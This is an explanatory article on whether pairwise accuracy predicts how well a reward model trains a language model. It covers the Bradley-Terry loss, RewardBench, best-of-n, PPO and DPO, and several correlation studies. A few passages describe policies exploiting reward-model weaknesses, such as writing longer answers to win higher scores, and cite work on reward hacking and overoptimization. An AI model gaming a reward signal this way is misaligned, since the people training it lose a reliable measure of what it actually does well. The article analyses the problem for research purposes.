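# Why pairwise accuracy can misjudge the reward models used to align language models

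## What reward models do and how pairwise accuracy scores them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to improve the language model that writes the responses. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Researchers call the language model in the last step the policy.

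In an early success for RLHF, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, as described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). OpenAI then applied the method to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human evaluators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

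Developers can rarely measure a response's true reward, which is the quality they want from it, so they train the policy on a reward model's scores instead. The policy can learn the reward model's errors, which is why developers want to compare reward models before training starts. They usually do this with pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher.

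### Learning scores from comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons. For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the post's author. They showed human labellers two summaries at a time and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. The labels are noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In other projects, a language model or an automatic check picks the better response. Either way, each record contains a prompt x, a chosen response A and a rejected response B.

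To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model and fit it with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links these numbers to the verdicts. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, A)) turns this into σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then looks for the parameters under which the recorded verdicts are most probable, which means minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

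loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points lower.

Only the difference between two scores enters either formula, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy under the usual training objective. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and developers fix the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

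### Counting correct pairs

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a formal definition. Write g for the true reward and D for a distribution over pairs of responses to a prompt x. Then

accuracy = E( 1( sign(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = sign(g(x, A) − g(x, B)) ) )

where E averages over pairs drawn from D, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. The accuracy on a set of prompts is the mean over the prompts. A tie in the reward model's scores counts as correct only if the true rewards tie as well. In practice nobody has g, so the recorded label takes its place, and the formula reduces to counting the pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score.

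Take five pairs, each from a different prompt, with invented scores:

| Pair | Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Difference | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 | yes |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1.5 | +1.2 | yes |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 | yes |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | no |
| 5 | 3.0 | −1.0 | +4.0 | yes |

The model ranks four of the five pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. The chosen response in pair 2 scores lower than the rejected response in pair 1, but this doesn't affect the accuracy because the two responses answer different prompts. Pairs 3 and 5 count equally, although the chosen response leads by 0.1 in pair 3 and by 4 in pair 5.

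If the reward model had got pair 4 badly wrong, with a difference of −6 instead of −0.2, its accuracy would still be 80%, but the average training loss over the five pairs would rise from 0.38 to 1.42. Pairwise accuracy, which people use to compare finished reward models, therefore doesn't reflect the size of a model's errors, although the training loss does.

### Why accuracy became the standard test

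The alternative is to train a policy with each candidate reward model and judge the policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run the gold-standard test but prohibitively expensive. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune one 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning on one task. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also point out that when a trained policy turns out badly, one cannot tell from its outputs whether the reward model or the subsequent training was at fault.

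Accuracy avoids both difficulties. Computing it takes one scoring pass over each response and no training run. Developers already have suitable labels, since they can set aside part of their preference data for testing. Accuracy is also easy to track. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by about 1.1% when they doubled the training data and by about 1.8% when they doubled the size of the reward model.

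Accuracy on held-out human preferences has a low ceiling, however, because labellers often disagree with each other and no reward model can match all of them. On the older test sets, it tops out somewhere between 60 and 70%. This was one motive for the benchmark that set the pattern for the field. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs in which one response is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other, so a good reward model should get every pair right. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as correct if the chosen one scores higher.

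The core of the benchmark has 2,985 trios in four sections:

| Section | Trios | What separates chosen from rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Mostly a strong model's answer against a weaker model's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers of similar quality, or a polished answer that misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer; for 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, an answer against a needless refusal |
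| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code against buggy code in six languages; human solutions to mathematics problems against flawed model solutions |

The overall score is a weighted average of the section accuracies, in which a fifth section, made up of older preference test sets, counts half as much as each of the others. Guessing gives 50%. The best open reward model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the original as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The new benchmark mostly compares one correct response with three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%, but its main measure is still how often the reward model scores the correct response highest.

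### Best-of-n: picking one response from a list

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Responses selected this way can also serve as training data, as they did when Meta fine-tuned Llama 2.

Best-of-n only requires that the reward model rank the right response first. As Stiennon and colleagues note, the procedure is unaffected by any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, so doubling every score has no effect. The order of the other n − 1 responses doesn't matter either.

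A larger n brings higher scores and takes the output further from what the policy would have written without selection. Researchers measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a changed policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E( log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )

with the average taken over responses y that π writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would seldom produce.

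For best-of-n there is a shortcut. Rank every possible response by score, and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw from the policy is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws crowds towards the top, with density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a policy with two possible responses, each with probability one half. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when each possible response is so improbable that n draws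 will rarely repeat one, which is plausible for long texts and moderate n.

### Policy gradient: training on graded scores

In the second use the scores change the policy itself. A policy-gradient method repeats a short loop: the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of responses that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest. The common variants are PPO, RLOO and GRPO. All of them serve to maximise

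E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over the training prompts and the policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

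Here the distances between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the policy writes four responses and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 2.5, so the update favours the last two. If the scores were 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 3.4, the average would be 1.75 and the update would favour only the last response. Pairwise accuracy is the same in both cases because the order is the same.

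The same dependence appears in the policy that maximises the objective exactly, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

At β = 0.5, if one response scores 1 point higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4. With a 2-point lead, the factor is about 55. Halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling β. The speed of training also depends on how widely the scores vary across the policy's likely responses.

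During training, the reward model scores on-policy responses, those the current policy has just written, so the responses change as the policy does. A benchmark instead uses fixed pairs of responses, mostly written by other models. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on such off-policy pairs can mislead if they differ much from the responses the reward model scores during training.

### DPO: labelling pairs

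The third use turns the scores back into preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on chosen and rejected responses with no reinforcement learning. Its loss is

loss = −log σ( β log( π(A|x)/π₀(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x)/π₀(B|x) ) )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π₀), which is computed from the policy's own probabilities, in place of the reward model's score. Minimising this loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

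The original form of DPO needs no separate reward model because people supply the labels. But human labels are expensive, and a developer may want fresh ones for each new version of the policy. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a common workaround among open-source developers, who train a reward model on existing preference datasets and then use it to label the policy's new responses. The paper cites a case in which a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters supplied useful labels over repeated rounds of training. It conjectures that the approach works because a model that judges responses usually generalises better than one that writes them.

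To make preference pairs for DPO, a developer samples two or more responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and marks a higher-scoring one as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. DPO then uses only these labels, not the scores. Of the three uses, this one is closest to what pairwise accuracy measures, because a wrongly ordered pair becomes a wrong label and trains the policy towards the worse response. This is true only of the pairs the developer forms. A developer who samples eight responses and keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring ones never uses how the reward model ordered the six in between.

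### Gold rewards in experiments

Testing whether accuracy predicts the quality of a trained policy requires measuring that quality, but researchers can't observe the true reward. Human ratings are the obvious substitute, but collecting enough of them is expensive because the effects are often small and an experiment may need measurements at many points in many training runs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Because this setup treats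 the gold model's scores as correct, the researchers could find the right answer for any response at almost no cost.

The method is still in use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and deliberately smaller proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, so the gold model should be too complex for a proxy to capture fully. Wen and colleagues instead trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base, corrupting a different share of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine.

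A gold reward measures only how well a policy satisfies the gold model. Gao and colleagues say the main gap in their experiments is the difference between labels and what people actually want, which arises, for instance, when a labeller picks a response that merely looks right. They add that reward models may resemble each other in ways that a reward model and a human do not. The proxy and gold models are often built from similar language models, and a weakness they share will not show up as an error. Gold labels are also more consistent than human ones, because the response with the higher gold score is always labelled as preferred. A proxy could therefore in principle reach 100% accuracy, far above the ceiling on real preference data. Some later experiments add noise to the labels for this reason.

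The choice of gold model can also introduce circularity. For its smaller policies, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a gold model that it describes as one of the top performers on RewardBench. This is a sensible choice for a paper on another subject, but a study of pairwise accuracy that chose its gold model this way would be relying on the measure it was testing.

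With those limits, gold rewards let researchers compare a reward model's accuracy with the quality of the trained policy, and one can improve without the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that accuracy more directly measures how well a reward model has learned preferences, but that the goal is a good policy, which often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. This raises the question of when higher accuracy means a better policy.

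## How well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

To test how well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model, researchers have to measure the accuracy of several reward models, train or steer a policy with each, and compare the policies. Few groups have done this, because it requires the training runs that measuring accuracy is meant to avoid. The first evidence came from work on another question.

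### Early signs

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could replace human labellers. They trained some reward models on human preferences and others on the preferences of PaLM 2, a Google language model. They used each reward model to train a policy by policy gradient, and people judged the policies' responses. They also measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences.

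| Task | Source of labels | Reward model accuracy | Human verdict on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Human | 79.3% | Beat the starting model 73% of the time |
| Summarisation | AI | 74.2% | Beat the starting model 71% of the time |
| Helpful dialogue | Human | 76.0% | Beat the starting model 64% of the time |
| Helpful dialogue | AI | 67.8% | Beat the starting model 63% of the time |
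| Harmless dialogue | Human | 72.1% | 76% of responses harmless |
| Harmless dialogue | AI | 69.7% | 88% of responses harmless |

Human labels gave the more accurate reward model on every task, but the differences between policies were not statistically significant on the first two tasks, and on harmless dialogue the less accurate reward model produced the safer policy. Lee and colleagues consider the accuracy gap natural, since the human-labelled reward models were trained on the same kind of data used to test them. Part of their higher accuracy may come from training on the preferences of one group of labellers.

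A second comparison, on summaries, used only AI labels. One prompt simply asked PaLM 2 which summary was better, while the other gave it detailed instructions and had it reason before answering. The detailed prompt produced labels that agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with this less accurate reward model had a significantly higher win rate than the other policy.

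Lee and colleagues warn that one pair of policies is too few for a firm conclusion. A third reward model in the same paper fits the conventional expectation better. It learned from the labels of a much smaller version of PaLM 2 and reached only 66.4% accuracy. The policy trained with it beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the 74.2% reward model. Accuracy was nearly 8 points lower and the win rate was 3 points lower, though the difference in win rate was again too small to be significant.

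*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. The policies were three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with roughly 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. They were trained to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers trained these for between 2 and 5,730 steps, obtaining accuracies of 49 to 69% for relevance, 64 to 77% for factuality and 44 to 70% for completeness. They then trained the policies with PPO, stopping a run if the KL divergence passed a threshold. The result held on all three tasks and at all three model sizes. Chen and colleagues attribute it to overfitting by the most accurate reward models.

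The judges are the weak point of this experiment. Three further reward models graded the policies, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. They were only about one percentage point more accurate than the best reward models under test, so a low grade could easily be the judge's error. The experiment also measures accuracy as the share of correct binary classifications, not the share of correctly ordered pairs.

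Training a reward model for longer usually makes it more accurate, but it also changes the scores in other ways, which confounds the comparison. In the runs with the smallest T5, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable scores than the most accurate one on relevance, higher and steadier scores on factuality, and lower and more variable scores on completeness. Any of these differences might matter more than accuracy, though none is consistent across all three. Chen and colleagues list the single dataset, the T5 models and the single reward model architecture as limitations. The experiment gives reason to doubt that the most accurate reward model always produces the best policy, but it is weak evidence that a middling level of accuracy is ideal, especially for models thousands of times larger.

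### Ten reward models with corrupted labels

Wen and colleagues wanted enough comparisons to calculate a proper correlation. Their ten reward models, which differ in how many training labels they flipped, give 90 combinations of a gold model and a proxy. For each combination, accuracy is how often the proxy orders RewardBench's response pairs the way the gold model does. They then used each reward model to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts, once using best-of-n with n = 1,280, which took about 35 million sampled responses, and once using PPO with no KL penalty.

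To score the outcome they defined a normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

J is the average gold reward of a policy's responses. π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π\* is the policy optimised against the gold model with the same settings. Suppose the starting policy averages 1.0, the gold-trained policy 3.0 and the proxy-trained policy 2.5. The ratio is (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 0.75, so training against the proxy achieved three quarters of the improvement from training against the gold model. A ratio of 0 means no improvement, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse.

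Wen and colleagues offer the ratio as a practical estimate of "policy regret". Regret normally means the shortfall from the best achievable result, so lower is better, and their own formal definition follows that convention. But a higher ratio means a better policy, so the positive correlation they report between accuracy and regret means that more accurate reward models gave better policies.

| Measure of agreement between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
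|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the two rankings. All three are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. The last row shows how highly the policy from the most accurate reward model ranks among the candidates. The score is 1 if that policy is the best, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, averaged over the gold models. With nine candidates, picking at random would average (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9)/9, or 0.31.

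The abstract calls the correlation weak, which seems too harsh. A Pearson correlation of 0.75 means that accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation in outcomes under best-of-n, and 0.64 means about 41% under PPO. Choosing a reward model by accuracy clearly beats choosing at random, but it often misses the one that produces the best policy. Wen and colleagues found that reward models of similar accuracy could give quite different results. They attribute the higher correlation under best-of-n to that procedure being more stable and staying closer to what the starting policy would write.

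A follow-up with the same reward models varied the KL penalty in PPO. The Spearman correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 at a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.10. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38 over the same settings. The main experiment also used no penalty, but its Spearman correlation was 0.61. Since these two estimates of the same quantity differ by 0.13, the gap between 0.61 for PPO and 0.75 for best-of-n is not very reliable either. All 90 combinations rest on ten reward models and ten trained policies, so the effective sample is smaller than 90.

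More fundamentally, randomly flipped labels may not resemble the errors reward models make in practice. Random flips add noise to a reward model's preferences without making it favor any particular kind of answer. Real reward models tend to have systematic biases, such as scoring long answers too highly, which a policy can learn to exploit during training by writing longer answers. It can't exploit random noise as consistently. The experiment may therefore make accuracy look more predictive than it is, because it leaves out the errors that policies can exploit most easily. All ten reward models also share a base model, so the proxy and gold models are more likely to have the same weaknesses, which is the usual problem with gold rewards.

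Wen and colleagues also compared reward models that differed in other ways, always using best-of-n. One set had different base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another had been trained on different amounts of the same data. The correlation was considerably lower in the second set, which the researchers suggest may be because those reward models were so similar in accuracy. They also used existing open reward models to each pick the best of 32 responses, and had GPT-4o grade the results on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Higher RewardBench accuracy again went with better grades, but the grades fluctuated among reward models of similar accuracy. Changing the test prompts, the responses or the number of responses per prompt also altered the correlations.

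### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used human judgments instead of a gold reward. They chose nine popular, recent reward models with high RewardBench scores, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Every reward model scored all the responses. For each reward model, the team used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response from a random lower position in the ranking as the rejected one, with the same random positions for every model. They then trained nine policies with DPO, changing only the reward model used to label the responses.

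The judges were visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two anonymous models and vote for one. Over six days in September 2024, they cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and, for comparison, three untrained models. The team computed a range of measures for each reward model to see which would predict the results. These measures became a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One of them was pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes, which the table shows beside the result.

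| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
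| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

The starting model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. The range of scores is narrow, since a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes on the Arena's scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way.

Of the measures computed on human preferences, accuracy predicted the Arena scores best, and measures that look more sophisticated predicted them worst. One of these measures uses the reward model's judgements on all the votes to rank the 20 language models in the data by how often the reward model favours each, then compares this ranking with the human one. Agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B produced the ranking closest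 to the human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. This is possible because errors on single pairs can cancel out over thousands of votes. They cancel less readily in training, because DPO learns from one pair at a time.

Frick and colleagues state in their conclusion that their evaluations reach a correlation of 0.77 with downstream performance, without specifying which measure this is. For overall accuracy, the figures in the table give a Pearson correlation of about 0.71. Either number is very uncertain with nine reward models. The standard way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation, which turns it into a quantity z with a known standard error:

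z = ½ · ln((1 + 0.77) / (1 − 0.77)) = 1.02

standard error = 1/√(9 − 3) = 0.41

95% interval for z = 1.02 ± 1.96 · 0.41 = 0.22 to 1.82

Converting the ends of the interval back with the hyperbolic tangent gives a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95. The same steps for the correlation of 0.71 give a range of 0.09 to 0.93. The data are compatible with accuracy being anything from a nearly useless predictor to a nearly perfect one.

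Much of the correlation also comes from the two Athene reward models, which share several creators with PPE and have the highest accuracy and the best policies. Among the other seven models, the correlation drops to about 0.28. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was less accurate than a baseline that scored 59.8% by favouring the longer response, yet its policy finished fourth.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt, such as coding, mathematics or instruction following, predicted the trained policy's Arena score better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. This is plausible, but they tried many ways of combining the accuracies on the same nine policies, and 0.80 is the highest correlation they found. The best of many noisy estimates is usually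 too high.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results, so among these strong reward models the higher-ranked ones tended to produce worse policies. Yet accuracy on a different set of pairs was the best predictor available. Frick and colleagues note that they tested only one base model and one training method, and that PPO might require different qualities in a reward model.

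### RewardBench 2 and the question of lineage

Malik and colleagues tested their new benchmark on a larger scale. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier test sets. In five areas, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones. The sixth, called Ties, has questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. The benchmark is much harder than its predecessor. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored 89.0 on the original and 66.5 on the new version.

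Malik and colleagues could test many reward models with best-of-n because it involved no training. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual recall, instruction following and more. Each of 113 reward models was then used to select the response it scored highest for each prompt. The average RewardBench 2 score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven tasks. Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91 if the reward models are treated as independent. They weren't entirely independent, because many were variants that the team had trained from a few base models and two collections of preference data.

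Of the areas tested, Factuality had the highest correlation with results overall, and the mathematics section predicted performance on mathematics and coding especially well. Staying on topic and Ties correlated less, perhaps because none of the seven tasks directly requires those skills.

With PPO, however, reward models with higher benchmark scores produced better policies only up to a point. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version that the Allen Institute had trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

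The study's design may exaggerate this plateau because the team reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model across a variety of training settings. A reward model that works only briefly, or only with the right settings, then looks as good as one that works reliably.

The plateau held only when the reward model and the policy were closely related. Some of the 17 reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1. These had some of the highest benchmark scores but often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Training with a second KL penalty didn't close the gap. Performance also dropped, though less, when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO.

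The two mismatched models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, share the Llama 3.1 8B base model but differ in later stages of training. The team tested only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. It is therefore unknown whether the loss is greater between unrelated families. The cause is also unknown, although a reward model might be best at judging the kind of text that its own base model tends to write.

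For policy-gradient training, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the reward model itself. They consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to choosing an off-the-shelf reward model for best-of-n sampling.

*RewardEval*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, is very probably the same work as RewardBench 2 under a new title, so its similar results are probably not an independent replication. Apart from the name, the two abstracts match almost word for word, and both report a 20-point drop in scores from the original benchmark.

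### Why the results differ

A correlation of 0.87 in one study and a negative one in another look irreconcilable, but part of the difference is a matter of which reward models the researchers compared. Correlations shrink when the range of candidates narrows. If the correlation is r in a broad group, and one selects a subgroup whose accuracies spread only k times as widely, the expected correlation in the subgroup is

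r′ = k·r / √(1 − r² + k²·r²)

assuming a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. Starting from 0.87, halving the spread gives 0.66, and cutting it to a quarter gives 0.40. The relationship hasn't changed, only the share of the variation that accuracy can account for.

Malik and colleagues deliberately included reward models with a wide range of scores, while Frick and colleagues picked theirs from the top of RewardBench because those would be the hardest to tell apart. Most developers also have to choose among several good reward models, and the evidence that accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model is weakest for that choice.

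A narrow range can't by itself make a correlation negative. With nine reward models, the negative correlation could be due to chance, or developers may have tuned their reward models to the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found a hint of such tuning, because scores on the original and new benchmarks agreed less closely for outside reward models than for those they had trained themselves.

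How well accuracy predicts quality also depends on the training method. In both studies that tried best-of-n and PPO, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n better. This is to be expected, because best-of-n, like accuracy, uses only the order of the scores on a fixed policy's responses, while PPO also depends on the distances between scores and changes the policy during training. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model for one policy need not be the best for another, which agrees with the finding on lineage. DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, relies on order and a fixed set of responses, as best-of-n does, but their estimate is too imprecise to show whether accuracy predicts its results similarly well.

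The two studies also measure accuracy differently. Wen and colleagues measured agreement with a gold model, without label noise, on the same prompts they later used to judge the policies. Frick and colleagues took both the test pairs and the final policy scores from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model that had learned the tastes of Arena users would do well on both. They also used a second set of test pairs, less closely related to the Arena scores, in which one response is verifiably correct and the other isn't. Average accuracy on those pairs has a correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena scores, against 0.71 for accuracy on human preferences. A lower correlation makes sense for less closely related pairs, but nine policies are too few to establish a difference that small. If a developer's users differ from the people who labelled the test pairs, the relationship will probably be weaker than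 either study found.

More training runs would make most of these disagreements easier to settle. If the true correlation between accuracy and policy quality among good reward models were 0.5, a study would need about 29 reward models, each with its own trained policy, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Lee and colleagues had two policies in their direct comparison, Frick and colleagues had nine, Wen and colleagues had ten, and Malik and colleagues had 17.

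## What a count of correct pairs leaves out of a ranking

Pairwise accuracy tests a reward model on two responses at a time, but best-of-n sampling uses the model to choose one response out of many. A ranking of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Accuracy gives each pair the same weight, whether it determines which response ranks first or which ranks ninth.

### Two reward models and ten responses

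Suppose a policy writes ten responses to a prompt, with true rewards from 10 for the best to 1 for the worst. Reward model C orders nine of them correctly but puts the worst on top. Reward model D puts the best on top and ranks the other nine in reverse order.

- C's ranking: 1, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2
- D's ranking: 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Ten responses form 45 pairs. Reward model C ranks the worst response first but orders the other nine correctly, so it gets 36 pairs right, an accuracy of 80%. Reward model D ranks the best response first but orders the other nine in reverse, so it gets only nine pairs right, an accuracy of 20%. Best-of-10 sampling picks the top-ranked response, so it returns the worst response with C and the best with D.

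The result changes when the reward model picks from fewer responses. The table gives the average true reward of its pick when k of the ten responses are drawn at random.

| k | Perfect reward model | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

At k = 2, each model makes a single pairwise judgement, so the more accurate one does better. C's results then decline because larger draws are more likely to include the one response it badly misjudges, and D overtakes it at k = 5. Measuring accuracy on pairs of a policy's own responses amounts to a best-of-2 test, but developers often use a much larger n.

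This error is harder to see in pairwise accuracy when the list is longer. If a reward model ranks the worst of n responses first and orders the rest correctly, it gets n − 1 pairs wrong, which is 2/n of all pairs. At n = 100, its accuracy is still 98%.

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly always puts the best response first, so it is optimal for best-of-n. Slightly lower accuracy still limits how bad the chosen response can be, since a reward model can only put the tenth-best response first by wrongly ranking it above all nine better ones. But this guarantee is weak. To be sure that best-of-100 returns one of the ten best responses, the reward model can get at most nine of the 4,950 pairs wrong, an accuracy of 99.8%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, put the top scores on the original RewardBench at just over 95%, and they consider that benchmark too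 easy.

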